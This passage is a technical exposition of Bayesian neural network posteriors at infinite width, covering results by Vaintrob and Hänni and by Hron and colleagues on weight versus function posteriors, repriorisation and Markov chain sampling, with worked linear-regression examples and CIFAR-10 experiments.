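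The reverse construction turns an infinitely wide network with low reduced entropy into a small one. At each layer, the kernel has only a few directions in which the hidden units vary a lot. For instance, if the kernel's eigenvalues add up to at most 1, at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. Vaintrob and Hänni sample polynomially many units and preserve their behaviour in these directions, where most of the learning takes place. In the other directions, they replace the learned behaviour with fresh noise from the prior, and they prove that this barely changes the output. Because the small network agrees with the infinite one at every input, up to a small error, they can apply standard generalisation bounds for small networks to the infinite posterior.

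The theorem requires a bounded, Lipschitz and non-polynomial nonlinearity, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. Vaintrob and Hänni take the existence of the mean-field limit from earlier work. The limit can be a mixture if several solutions are equally good. The proof treats the accuracy levels as constants with a fixed gap between them, and the exponents of the polynomials grow with depth. Since a polynomial could be $d^2$ or $d^{20}$, the equivalence does not predict how many examples a real network needs. It also leaves out finite but superpolynomial widths, which Vaintrob and Hänni defer to a companion paper.

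The theorem also does not bound the computing time. Polynomially many examples may determine a parity function, but sampling from the posterior could still take exponential time. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find this posterior.

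## What the limit says about the weights

Hron and colleagues also found that, in a very wide network, observing the data barely changes the distribution of any small set of weights, but it changes the joint distribution of all the weights by an amount that does not shrink as the width grows.

### What the data can change

Two weight settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ with the same outputs at the training inputs have the same likelihood, so by Bayes' rule they keep their prior odds:

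$$\frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta' \mid D)} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')}.$$

For example, a ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight computes the same function whether the weights are both 1 or are 2 and 1/2. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the density of the first setting is $e^{1.125}$, or about 3.1, times that of the second, and this ratio is the same in the posterior for any dataset.

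Two weight settings that compute the same function have equal posterior density if their prior densities are equal, which is why swapping hidden units produces equal peaks. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a paper on sampling Bayesian neural networks, also states the converse, that weight settings with equal posterior density compute the same function. The converse fails for a fixed dataset, because two different functions that agree at the training inputs have the same likelihood, and their weight settings then have equal posterior density if the priors are equal.

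The same argument describes the whole weight posterior. Let $F$ be the list of outputs at the training inputs. Then

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \int p(\theta \mid F)\, p(F \mid D)\, dF.$$

The data change the distribution of $F$, but the distribution of the weights given $F$ stays the same as under the prior. Statisticians call a model nonidentified if different parameter values give the data the same distribution. Poirier (1998) noted in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that such a model always has quantities whose distribution the data do not change. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, describes how, with unlimited data, the posterior for the part of the parameters that determines the distribution of the data concentrates at a point, while the rest keeps its prior distribution given that point. The distribution of a parameter that the data do not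 determine can still change if the parameter depends on the determined part under the prior. This is how the distribution of network weights changes, since it changes only because the distribution of the outputs does.

### A linear example

Bayesian linear regression shows how small these shifts can be. Hron and colleagues used it for intuition because its weight posterior has a closed form. It also describes the readout layer of a network with fixed hidden layers.

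Let the model have $n$ weights with independent priors $w_i \sim \mathcal N(0, 1/n)$, and let its output be $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose there is one training point, whose inputs are all 1 and whose target is $y = 1$, and the noise variance is 1. The output at this point is the sum of the weights. Its prior is $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and its posterior is $\mathcal N(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, whatever $n$ is. The posterior over the weights is Gaussian too, with mean and covariance

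$$\mathbb E[w_i \mid D] = \frac{1}{2n}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w \mid D) = \frac1n\left(I - \frac{1}{2n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of $n$ ones.

With $n = 10{,}000$, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean moves from 0 to 0.00005, which is 0.005 prior standard deviations, and its variance falls by 0.005%. It would take about 40,000 independent posterior samples of a single weight just to bring the standard error of its mean down to the size of this shift. A few dozen samples of the output would show the change there clearly.

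The output's mean moves because 10,000 shifts of 0.00005 add up to 0.5. Its variance halves because every pair of weights acquires a correlation of $-1/(2n-1)$, about $-0.00005$, and there are some 50 million pairs. If the weights were independent with the same individual distributions, the output would have the right mean, but its variance would be 0.99995 instead of 0.5.

The data affect only the direction in weight space along which all the weights increase equally. The $n-1$ directions perpendicular to it keep exactly their prior distribution. For example, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ is distributed as $\mathcal N(0, 2/n)$ both before and after the observation. Poirier described quantities of this kind.

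The KL divergence from posterior to prior shows how the change builds up as one looks at more weights. For the first $k$ weights, with $r = k/n$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac12\left[-\log\left(1 - \frac r2\right) - \frac r4\right],$$

which is about $k/(8n)$ when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. With 10,000 weights in total, this gives:

| Weights examined | KL divergence from posterior to prior |
|---|---|
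| 1 | 0.0000125 |
| 100 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | 0.081 |
| 10,000 | 0.222 |

The divergence depends only on the fraction of the weights that one examines, so for a fixed number of weights it vanishes as $n$ grows. For all the weights it is 0.222 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at every $n$. Adding the separate divergences of two halves of 5,000 weights gives only 0.163 nats, because the sum ignores the correlations between the halves.

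### One space for networks of every width

A sequence of distributions can converge only if they are all defined on the same space. Posteriors over functions meet this condition as the width grows, but posteriors over weights do not, because the number of weights changes with the width.

Hron and colleagues solve this problem with a construction from Matthews and colleagues. Every network in the sequence has infinitely many units in each hidden layer, with weights for all of them, but only the first $d_n^l$ units of layer $l$ feed into the next layer of the $n$-th network. In the linear example, there is an infinite list of weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and the $n$-th model adds up the first $n$. The unused weights do not enter the likelihood and are independent of the used ones under the prior, so their posterior equals their prior, and including them does not change the posterior over the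 used weights. All the posteriors are now distributions over infinite lists of numbers.

Weak convergence also requires a notion of distance between two such lists. The standard choice is equivalent to

$$\rho(\theta,\theta') = \sum_{i=1}^\infty 2^{-i}\min\big(1, |\theta_i - \theta_i'|\big).$$

Together, all the differences after the twentieth weight contribute less than one millionth to this distance. The total contribution of the weights after any given point shrinks toward zero as that point moves later, so a sequence of distributions converges weakly if and only if the distribution of every finite set of weights converges. Matthews and colleagues used the same distance for a function's values at a countable list of inputs. This causes little trouble for functions, because one normally wants predictions at only finitely many inputs. A network's output, however, depends on all the weights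 in use, and their number grows without bound.

### Small sets of weights return to their prior

Hron and colleagues proved that, in this sense, the posterior over all weights and biases except the output layer's biases converges weakly to the limit of the prior. Their result assumes an independent Gaussian prior and the conditions of the convergence theorem. It covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, as well as layers that have no trainable parameters.

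The weights that leave a growing layer therefore have the same limits as under the prior, which are zero in the standard parametrisation and independent standard Gaussians in the NTK parametrisation. Hidden-layer biases keep their Gaussian prior in both.

To see why, write $\omega_J$ for any finite set of weights in the NTK parametrisation. The ratio of their posterior density to their prior density is

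$$\frac{p(\omega_J \mid D)}{p(\omega_J)} = \frac{z_n(\omega_J)}{Z_n},$$

where $z_n(\omega_J)$ is the average likelihood when these weights are fixed and all others vary under the prior, and $Z_n$ is the average likelihood when every weight varies. Fixing a few weights changes only a few terms in a sum over very many units, and the factor $1/\sqrt{d^l}$ makes those terms vanish. The central limit theorem still applies to the remaining terms. The prior over functions therefore has the same limit whether or not one fixes $\omega_J$, so $z_n(\omega_J)$ and $Z_n$ converge to the same number. The ratio goes to 1, and the posterior of $\omega_J$ goes to its prior.

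In the linear example with 10,000 weights, fixing the first weight at three prior standard deviations above zero raises the average likelihood of the target by only 1.5%, because the remaining weights can compensate. The posterior density of the first weight at this value is therefore 1.5% higher than its prior density.

The output bias is different because this single parameter contributes a fixed share of the output's variance at every width. If we add a bias $b \sim \mathcal N(0,1)$ to the linear example, its posterior is $\mathcal N(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ for every $n$, while the posterior mean of each weight is only $1/(3n)$. In the general theorem, the posterior of the output bias converges to the one obtained by treating the bias and the rest of the output as independent under the prior and observing their noisy sum. The example also shows that weak convergence need not preserve dependence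 between parameters. The bias has a posterior correlation of $-0.5$ with the sum of the weights at every $n$, because a larger bias requires a smaller sum to fit the same observation. But its correlation with any single weight goes to zero, so in the limit the bias is independent of every finite set of weights.

The statement for the standard parametrisation is weaker than it looks. Suppose the training input in the linear example is $(\sqrt n, 0, \dots, 0)$ instead of all ones. The output still has prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and posterior $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but it now depends only on $w_1$. At every $n$, the mean of $w_1$ moves by half a prior standard deviation and its variance is halved. Yet its prior and posterior both converge to a point mass at zero, so the weight still "returns to its prior" under the standard parametrisation. Under the NTK parametrisation, the first weight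 has prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and posterior $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ at every $n$, so its posterior does not converge to its prior.

Wide networks avoid this case because the units in a layer are exchangeable under the prior, so the effect of the data spreads over all of them and each weight receives only a small part. The result also requires the dataset to stay fixed as the width grows. With $m$ perpendicular training inputs whose entries are $\pm1$, each weight's variance falls by a fraction $m/(2n)$. With 10,000 weights, that is 0.005% for one training point and 5% for 1,000.

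The result also depends on how the output and the likelihood scale with width. Under mean-field scaling with a log-likelihood multiplied by the width, the limiting posterior of a single unit differs from its prior. Vaintrob and Hänni describe it as the prior reweighted by a factor that depends on the data. In the earlier example with linear hidden units and a target of 2, let $v$ be a unit's readout weight and $h$ its value at the training input. Under the prior, they are independent with variance 1. The limiting posterior is proportional to the prior times $e^{\lambda v h}$, where $\lambda = 0.69$ is the remaining error, the target minus the prediction of 1.31. Both variances rise to 1.90, and the correlation between $v$ and $h$ rises from 0 to 0.69. Every unit in the layer has this distribution, however wide the layer is.

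The change can be more drastic in nonlinear networks. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, studied mean-field scaling when the width and the dataset grow together. For S-shaped units, they found that the posterior of a single unit's readout weights concentrates on a few discrete values, even though the prior is Gaussian. Each value corresponds to a different set of classes that activate the unit. If the output is divided by the square root of the width instead of using mean-field scaling, such learned changes are only a correction of order 1/width.

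### Why the result does not contradict learning

The weights can return to their prior while the predictions do not, even though a network with weights drawn from the prior would make predictions from the prior. In the linear example, this happens because the change in each weight vanishes as the width grows, but the number of weights grows just fast enough to keep their total effect on the output the same.

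Weak convergence does not capture this effect because it describes a fixed set of weights as the network grows. In the NTK parametrisation, the output at the training point of a model with 10,000 weights is the sum of those weights divided by 100, and its posterior mean is 0.5. In a model with a million weights, the first 10,000 are 1% of the total, and their sum divided by 100 has posterior mean 0.05. This mean goes to zero as the model grows further, as the theorem implies, but the output of each larger model depends on the sum of all its weights.

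Hron and colleagues acknowledge that one can therefore learn little about finite networks from their result. Using it to test an inference method can even be misleading. A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior would get almost exactly the right distribution for any individual weight of a very wide network except the output bias, but its predictions would be wrong. Histograms of individual weights can't reveal this fault, so one has to check the outputs.

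### Why the limiting weights do not define a function

The limit cannot be read as a distribution over the weights of an infinitely wide network. Hron and colleagues show why drawing an infinite list of weights and computing the function it defines would not recover the correct posterior over functions.

Under the standard parametrisation, all the weights in the linear example are zero in the limit, so their sum is zero, whereas the correct posterior for the output is $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. No other fixed rule for turning the limiting weights into an output can give this posterior, because any fixed function of a constant is constant. In a network with one hidden layer, the output bias still varies, but it only adds the same random number at every input, so the limiting weights give functions that are constant across inputs.

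Under the NTK parametrisation, the limiting weights are still random, but the output has no limit. For an infinite list of independent standard Gaussians, the natural definition is

$$f = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i.$$

For every $n$ the scaled sum has distribution $\mathcal N(0,1)$, but with probability 1 the sum for a particular list of weights does not converge as $n$ grows. Each time $n$ grows by a large factor, the sum is almost a fresh draw. For example, its values at $n = 10{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ have a correlation of only 0.1, because 99% of the weights in the second sum are not in the first.

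Without an output bias, NTK weights have the same limiting distribution for every dataset, so replacing this limit with another single rule for turning weights into functions would not give the right posterior for every dataset. In the linear example, the output has posterior $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ when the target is $1$ and $\mathcal N(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ when the target is $-1$, and a single rule applied to the same distribution of weights cannot produce both.

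If the rule may depend on the dataset, many rules work, at least for the function's values at a countable set of inputs, because an infinite list of independent Gaussians contains enough randomness to generate a sample from any such posterior. But then the information from the data is in the rule instead of the weights, and the network's architecture doesn't determine which rule to use. Hron and colleagues found no obvious way to define the map without restrictive assumptions about the weight posterior.

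### Distances over all the weights

One can measure the change in all the weights at once by computing the distance between the prior and posterior at each finite width and tracking it as the width grows. This does not require an infinite-dimensional limit, since both distributions are over the same weights. The result depends on which measure of distance is used.

The ratio of the posterior to the prior density is $\ell(f_\theta(X))/Z_n$, which depends on the weights only through the training outputs. The KL divergence between posterior and prior is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it has the same value whether computed over the weights, over functions or over the training outputs. This holds at every width and for the divergence in either direction. In the linear example, the divergence over the 10,000 weights is exactly that of $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ from $\mathcal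 N(0,1)$, about 0.222 nats.

For wide networks with Gaussian noise, Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, derived the limit of the divergence from prior to posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta\mid D}) \to \frac12\left[\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K)}{\sigma^2} + Y^\top\left(\frac{I}{\sigma^2} - (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\right)Y - \log\det\left(I + \frac{K}{\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

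Here $K$ is the limiting kernel matrix at the training inputs. The expression equals the divergence between the Gaussian process prior and its posterior, and it is positive unless $K$ is zero. The joint posterior over the weights therefore does not return to the prior, although a data-dependent change of variables can remove the remaining divergence. This is compatible with the 2020 result, which concerns only finite sets of weights.

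The size of the divergence depends on its direction. In the linear example, it is 0.40 nats from prior to posterior and 0.22 from posterior to prior. If the noise variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the values are 97 and 2.3. The value of 97 is so large because most functions drawn from the prior miss the target by many noise standard deviations, so the posterior gives them almost no probability. Neither divergence depends on $n$.

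The 2-Wasserstein distance, by contrast, depends on the units in which one measures the weights. In the linear example only one direction changes, so the distance under the NTK parametrisation is the same as between $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(1 - \sqrt{\tfrac12}\right)^2} \approx 0.58.$$

The standard parametrisation divides every weight by $\sqrt n$, so it also divides the distance by $\sqrt n$. The distance is 0.0058 for 10,000 weights and goes to zero as $n$ grows. Both parametrisations define the same random functions, so the shrinking distance doesn't measure how much the network has learned. Choosing other units could give any other rate. For example, multiplying the NTK weights by $\sqrt n$ would make the distance grow without bound.

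Even within the standard parametrisation, weak convergence does not imply convergence in Wasserstein distance. The prior converges weakly to a point mass at zero, but its 2-Wasserstein distance ($W_2$) from that point mass is 1 at every $n$, because there are $n$ weights and each has mean square $1/n$. $W_2$ uses Euclidean distance, which counts all the weights equally, whereas the distance behind weak convergence gives almost no importance to weights far down the list.

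For the linear example, the different measures of change are:

| Change from prior to posterior | Standard parametrisation | NTK parametrisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of one weight | $1/(2n)$ | $1/(2\sqrt n)$ |
| Mean of one weight, in prior standard deviations | $1/(2\sqrt n)$ | $1/(2\sqrt n)$ |
| KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, all weights | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2-Wasserstein distance, all weights | $0.58/\sqrt n$ | 0.58 |

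The second and third rows do not depend on the parametrisation, so they support the general claim that individual weights return to their prior but their joint distribution does not. A claim based on the last row needs to include its units.

KL divergence needs no units, but it can be too strict, as in the earlier example of a narrow Gaussian and a point mass. Hron and colleagues suggested in 2020 that it may be more useful to measure an approximation's accuracy in function space, where the units come from the data. An error of one kelvin in a predicted temperature means the same thing whether the network has 100 hidden neurons or 10,000.

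## A change of variables that makes the weight posterior simple

A network's weight posterior keeps a positive KL divergence from the prior however wide the network becomes. With Gaussian noise, almost all of this divergence comes from the readout layer, and the readout posterior has an exact formula given the hidden weights. In 2022 Hron and colleagues used this formula to define new coordinates in which a wide network's posterior nearly matches the prior. This change of variables, which they called repriorisation, can make the weights much easier to sample.

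### The linear case

Take a linear model with $H$ weights $v$, each with prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$, and $n$ training points. Let row $i$ of the $n \times H$ matrix $\Psi$ hold the inputs of training point $i$, so that the targets are $Y = \Psi v$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior over $v$ is Gaussian with covariance and mean

$$\Sigma = \left(I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Psi^\top\Psi\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma\,\Psi^\top Y.$$

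Subtracting the mean and rescaling gives a new variable,

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(v - \mu),$$

whose posterior is $\mathcal N(0, I)$, the same distribution that $v$ had before the data arrived. In the other direction, $v = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z$ turns any draw from the prior into an exact draw from the posterior.

In the earlier linear example, with one training point, a target of 1 and noise variance 1, every entry of $\Psi$ is $1/\sqrt H$. The map subtracts $1/(2\sqrt H)$ from each weight, then stretches by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ along the direction in which all the weights increase equally. It leaves the other $H-1$ directions unchanged.

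### From the linear model to the network

Now take a network in the NTK parametrisation. Let $u$ stand for all the weights and biases below the readout layer, and $v$ for the $H$ readout weights, where $H$ is the width of the last hidden layer. Redefine $\Psi$ as the matrix with entries

$$\Psi_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt H}\,h_j(x_i),$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is the value of unit $j$ in the last hidden layer at training input $x_i$. An output bias simply adds one more weight to $v$ and a constant column to $\Psi$.

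The training outputs are $\Psi v$, so for any fixed $u$ the network is the linear model above. The posterior of $v$ given $u$ is therefore $\mathcal N(\mu, \Sigma)$, with the same formulas for $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but both now depend on the hidden weights $u$. Repriorisation leaves $u$ unchanged and replaces $v$ with $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(v-\mu)$.

The posterior of $z$ given any hidden weights $u$ is a standard Gaussian, so $z$ and $u$ are independent under the posterior. This holds exactly at every width. The map is also invertible, so a sampler that works with $u$ and $z$ still targets the exact posterior of the finite network.

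### What remains for the hidden weights

To find the posterior of $u$, we average the likelihood over the readout weights:

$$p(u \mid D) \propto p(u)\int p(Y \mid u, v)\,p(v)\,dv.$$

There is no need to calculate the integral directly. Given $u$, the targets are the sum of $\Psi v$ and the noise, which are independent Gaussians with mean zero and covariance matrices $\Psi\Psi^\top$ and $\sigma^2 I$. So $Y$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\hat K + \sigma^2 I$, where $\hat K = \Psi\Psi^\top$, and the integral is its density at the observed targets:

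$$m(\hat K) = (2\pi)^{-n/2}\det(\hat K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1/2}\exp\left\{-\tfrac12\,Y^\top(\hat K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}Y\right\}.$$

This is the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process with kernel matrix $\hat K$. The main text of the 2022 paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, but the proof in the appendix includes it. The sign matters at finite width because, without it, large targets would favour hidden layers with small kernel values instead of large ones.

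The matrix $\hat K$ is the empirical kernel, an average over the units of the last hidden layer:

$$\hat K(x,x') = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{H}\sum_{j=1}^H h_j(x)\,h_j(x').$$

The hidden weights affect the marginal likelihood only through this average, which converges to the fixed NNGP kernel $K$ as the network widens. The factor $m(\hat K)$ is then nearly the same for all typical hidden weights, so it cancels when we normalise and leaves the prior $p(u)$.

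One example is a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, trained on a single input of length 1, with noise variance 0.1 and a target of 3, which is unusually large. The limiting kernel value is 1, and under the prior $\hat K$ varies around it with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/H}$. At width 100, a hidden layer whose kernel value is one standard deviation above 1 has a marginal likelihood 1.8 times that of a layer whose kernel value is exactly 1. At width 10,000 the ratio is only 1.07.

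### The theorem

The main theorem of Hron and colleagues makes this precise under the following conditions:

- The readout layer is linear.
- The prior over all the weights is an independent standard Gaussian in the NTK parametrisation.
- The likelihood is Gaussian with a fixed noise variance $\sigma^2 > 0$.
- As the narrowest hidden layer grows, $\hat K$ converges in probability to a constant matrix $K$ under the prior, and its mean also converges to $K$.

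Then the KL divergence from the prior $\mathcal N(0,I)$ to the posterior over $(u,z)$ goes to zero. The kernel condition holds for most common architectures, including convolutional and attention networks. The result also holds for the standard parametrisation if the map includes the factor $\sigma_w/\sqrt{d^{l-1}}$ for each layer.

Because $z$ has exactly its prior distribution given $u$, only the hidden weights contribute to the divergence. Their posterior density is the prior density times $m(\hat K)/\mathbb E[m(\hat K)]$, so

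$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(0,I)\,\|\,P_{u,z\mid D}\big) = \log \mathbb E\big[m(\hat K)\big] - \mathbb E\big[\log m(\hat K)\big],$$

where both averages are over the prior. By Jensen's inequality the right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if $m(\hat K)$ is constant. The first average converges because $m$ is a bounded continuous function. The logarithm in the second average is not bounded, since the determinant can be arbitrarily large. But the log-determinant grows no faster than the trace of $\hat K$, and this is why the theorem also requires the mean of $\hat K$ to converge.

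The theorem gives no rate, but when the fluctuations are small, the difference is about half the variance of $\log m(\hat K)$. In the ReLU example, the difference is about $27/H$ nats, or 0.027 nats at width 1,000.

In the original coordinates, the divergence also includes the average divergence from $\mathcal N(0,I)$ to the readout posterior $\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$. This term accounts for the entire positive limit in the previous section, 44.7 nats in the ReLU example. Repriorisation therefore removes nearly all of the divergence in a wide network.

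The calculation also extends the earlier result from finite sets of weights to all the hidden weights together. Their joint posterior converges to their prior in KL divergence, even though their number grows with the width. The readout weights still depend on the hidden weights, however. With one training point, the posterior mean of $v_j$ given the hidden weights is $\Psi_{1j}\,y/(\hat K + \sigma^2)$, so the data shift the readout weights of strongly active ReLU units the most and those of inactive units not at all.

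### Turning prior samples into posterior samples

The theorem suggests a way to sample a wide network's posterior without a Markov chain. We draw $u$ and $z$ from the prior, run the hidden layers on the training inputs, and compute $v = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z$. The readout weights then follow their exact posterior given $u$. The only error comes from drawing $u$ from its prior instead of its posterior, and it vanishes as the width grows.

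Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The distribution of the functions that these networks compute therefore also approaches the exact function posterior, provided the nonlinearities are continuous. Hron and colleagues illustrated this with three training points and three hidden layers of 16, 64 and 128 units, where the distribution of the functions came closer to the NNGP posterior as the width grew.

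For noiseless targets, there was already a method of this kind: the readout-only training described earlier, which Matthews, Hron and others introduced in 2017 as sample-then-optimise. If $\hat K$ is invertible, which requires at least as many readout weights as training points, gradient descent from initial readout weights $v_0$ ends at

$$v = v_0 + \Psi^\top(\Psi\Psi^\top)^{-1}(Y - \Psi v_0).$$

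Repriorisation gives the same formula when $\sigma^2$ goes to zero and $z = v_0$. Sample-then-optimise can be extended to noisy data by adding fresh noise to the targets and penalising the distance from $v_0$, but this adds $n$ random numbers, so the starting weights no longer determine the final ones. Repriorisation is one-to-one even with noise, which makes it possible to run a Markov chain in the new coordinates and correct the remaining error.

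### Why it has to be the readout layer

In a network with one input, one output and a single layer of linear hidden units, the input and readout weights have interchangeable roles, so transforming either layer works. Hron and colleagues showed that with nonlinear units, transforming the input weights instead of the readout weights can fail.

Suppose we map the input weights of the ReLU network to their conditional posterior and leave the readout weights unchanged. The posterior in the new coordinates can approach the prior only if the joint posterior of the readout weights approaches their prior, which it does not. Under the prior, the scaled sum $\sum_j v_j/\sqrt H$ has distribution $\mathcal N(0,1)$. Since ReLU units have a positive mean, this sum correlates with the output, and in the example with target 3 its posterior mean approaches 1.54 as the width grows. The published proof uses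 the mean of a single readout weight instead. That argument has a gap, because the single-weight mean shrinks like $1/\sqrt H$, but the sum gives the same conclusion.

Hron and colleagues also tried a map based on the neural tangent kernel, which changes every layer at once by solving a linearised version of the network. It was sometimes competitive, but it performed worse overall and needed far more computation. They suggest it performed worse because it turns prior samples into samples from the distribution that gradient descent produces, rather than from the posterior.

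### Computing the map

A sampler needs the posterior density in the new coordinates at every step. Hron and colleagues obtain everything from one Cholesky factorisation. One can write the calculation as follows:

1. Run the hidden layers on the training inputs to get $\Psi$.
2. Factorise $\sigma^2 I + \Psi^\top\Psi = U^\top U$, where $U$ is upper triangular.
3. Solve $U^\top a = \Psi^\top Y$ for $a$, and then $Uv = a + \sigma z$ for the readout weights.
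4. Compute the log posterior density, which up to a constant is

$$-\tfrac12\|u\|^2 - \tfrac12\|z\|^2 - \sum_j \log U_{jj} - \frac{\|Y\|^2 - \|a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The map in step 3 uses $\sigma U^{-1}$ in place of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The two differ only by a rotation of $z$, which does not change a standard Gaussian.

The factorisation takes on the order of $H^3$ operations and memory for $H^2$ numbers. This is a third of the computation needed to find the mean, the square root and the determinant separately. A network with several outputs needs only one factorisation. For networks much wider than the dataset, a second version works with an $n \times n$ matrix instead and takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. In the reported timings, a step with repriorisation took at most 1.5 times as long as a step without it.

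For a network of width 1,024 and 40,960 training points, the $H \times H$ factorisation requires about 1/64,000 of the computation of the one in exact Gaussian process regression. But regression needs only one factorisation, while the sampler has to form $\Psi^\top\Psi$ and factorise again at every step, so over a million steps it requires much more computation in total. Its advantage is that it samples the posterior of the finite network instead of the infinite-width limit.

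### Longer steps

Hron and colleagues used Langevin Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that moves the weights along the gradient of the log posterior density and adds random noise. Their version, underdamped Langevin, also gives the weights momentum.

In a linear model, the posterior is narrow in directions that the data determine well, with a standard deviation of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and as wide as the prior in other directions. The chain's steps must be small enough for the narrow directions, so crossing the wide ones takes many steps. Repriorisation gives every direction a standard deviation of 1, which allows steps about $\sqrt n/\sigma$ times as long, or 160 times as long with 256 training points and $\sigma = 0.1$.

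For a nonlinear network, a small KL divergence does not guarantee this benefit, because two densities can be close while their gradients differ. Hron and colleagues therefore also proved that, as the width grows, the gradient of the log posterior density approaches that of a standard Gaussian, except in a region whose posterior probability vanishes. A chain could still get stuck in that region, although they did not see this happen.

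They also plotted two-dimensional slices of the posterior for a network with one hidden layer, through three solutions that gradient descent had found. The solutions lay on separate peaks in the original coordinates, but in the new coordinates these peaks faded as the width increased. This is compatible with the network's symmetries. Swapping two hidden units still leaves the posterior density unchanged, but a standard Gaussian has the same symmetry and only one peak.

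### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Successive states of a Markov chain are correlated, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent samples. The effective sample size estimates how many independent samples would give an average of the same precision. For $S$ states whose values $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho_k$, it is

$$\frac{S}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{S-1}\left(1-\frac kS\right)\rho_k}.$$

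If $\rho_k = 0.9^k$, for instance, a long chain has an effective sample size of about $S/19$. Hron and colleagues calculated the effective sample size for 100 random projections of the weights, and also of the outputs at 5,000 test images.

They treated CIFAR-10 classification as regression on the labels, with $\sigma = 0.1$. For each network and each set of coordinates, they tuned the step size and damping to maximise the effective sample size. The main comparisons gave these results:

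| Network | Training images | Gain in effective sample size per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 256 | about 50 times |
| Fully connected, width 1,024 | 1,024, 10,240 and 40,960 | about 10 times for each |
| ResNet-20 | 1,024 | at least 10 times |
| ResNet-20 | 10,240 | none |

The fully connected networks had three hidden layers. With 256 images, repriorisation helped at every width from 32 to 1,024, and the gain increased with width. The chain ran for three million steps, and every 25th state was kept. Once the width exceeded the number of images, the effective sample size was close to the number of states kept.

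The tenfold gain with 40,960 images is harder to explain, because the dataset is then 40 times larger than the width and the theorem implies little about this case. For the projections that mixed most slowly, the gain was up to 200-fold. A second diagnostic, $\hat R$, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. When $\hat R^2$ was near 1 with repriorisation, it was still around 100 for the ordinary chains. The ordinary chains had therefore not converged, so their effective sample sizes are rough estimates at best.

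The ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, had 128 to 512 channels per layer. Hron and colleagues suggest that there was no gain at 10,240 images either because the dataset was far larger than the width or because neither chain had come close to equilibrium after three million steps. If the chains were still far from equilibrium, we cannot tell from the comparison which one is better.

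These chains also omitted the accept-or-reject step that corrects the errors of a finite step size, so they sampled the posterior only approximately. Hron and colleagues instead chose step sizes at which this step would have accepted more than 98% of moves on average. They also found a gain in a smaller experiment that used a softmax likelihood with the same Gaussian map, a case the theorem does not cover.

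Width may also help samplers that don't use a change of variables. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that they work well in sufficiently overparametrised networks.

### Proposals that preserve the prior

If the posterior is almost a standard Gaussian, a sampler can use proposals that suit a standard Gaussian exactly. *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti, 2025) combines repriorisation with one such sampler, preconditioned Crank–Nicolson (pCN).

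An ordinary random walk proposes $\theta' = \theta + \beta w$, where $w$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and $\beta$ is the step size. In $d$ dimensions, this increases the squared length of $\theta$ by about $\beta^2 d$, so proposals tend to move away from the region where a standard Gaussian has almost all its probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the chain would accept only about one proposal in two million. To keep the acceptance rate steady as $d$ grows, $\beta$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

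The pCN sampler also shrinks the current state slightly:

$$\theta' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;\theta + \beta w.$$

If $\theta$ has distribution $\mathcal N(0,I)$, so does $\theta'$, in any number of dimensions. Elliptical slice sampling combines two vectors in the same way but chooses the angle adaptively. In *MCMC Methods for Functions* (2012), Cotter, Roberts, Stuart and White derived pCN and related samplers for problems where the unknown is a function, aiming for a mixing speed that does not depend on how finely the function is discretised.

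Since the proposal already preserves the prior, the acceptance probability involves only the ratio of the posterior to the prior density. In the new coordinates this ratio is proportional to $m(\hat K)$, so the chain accepts a move from kernel $\hat K$ to kernel $\hat K'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{m(\hat K')}{m(\hat K)}\right\}.$$

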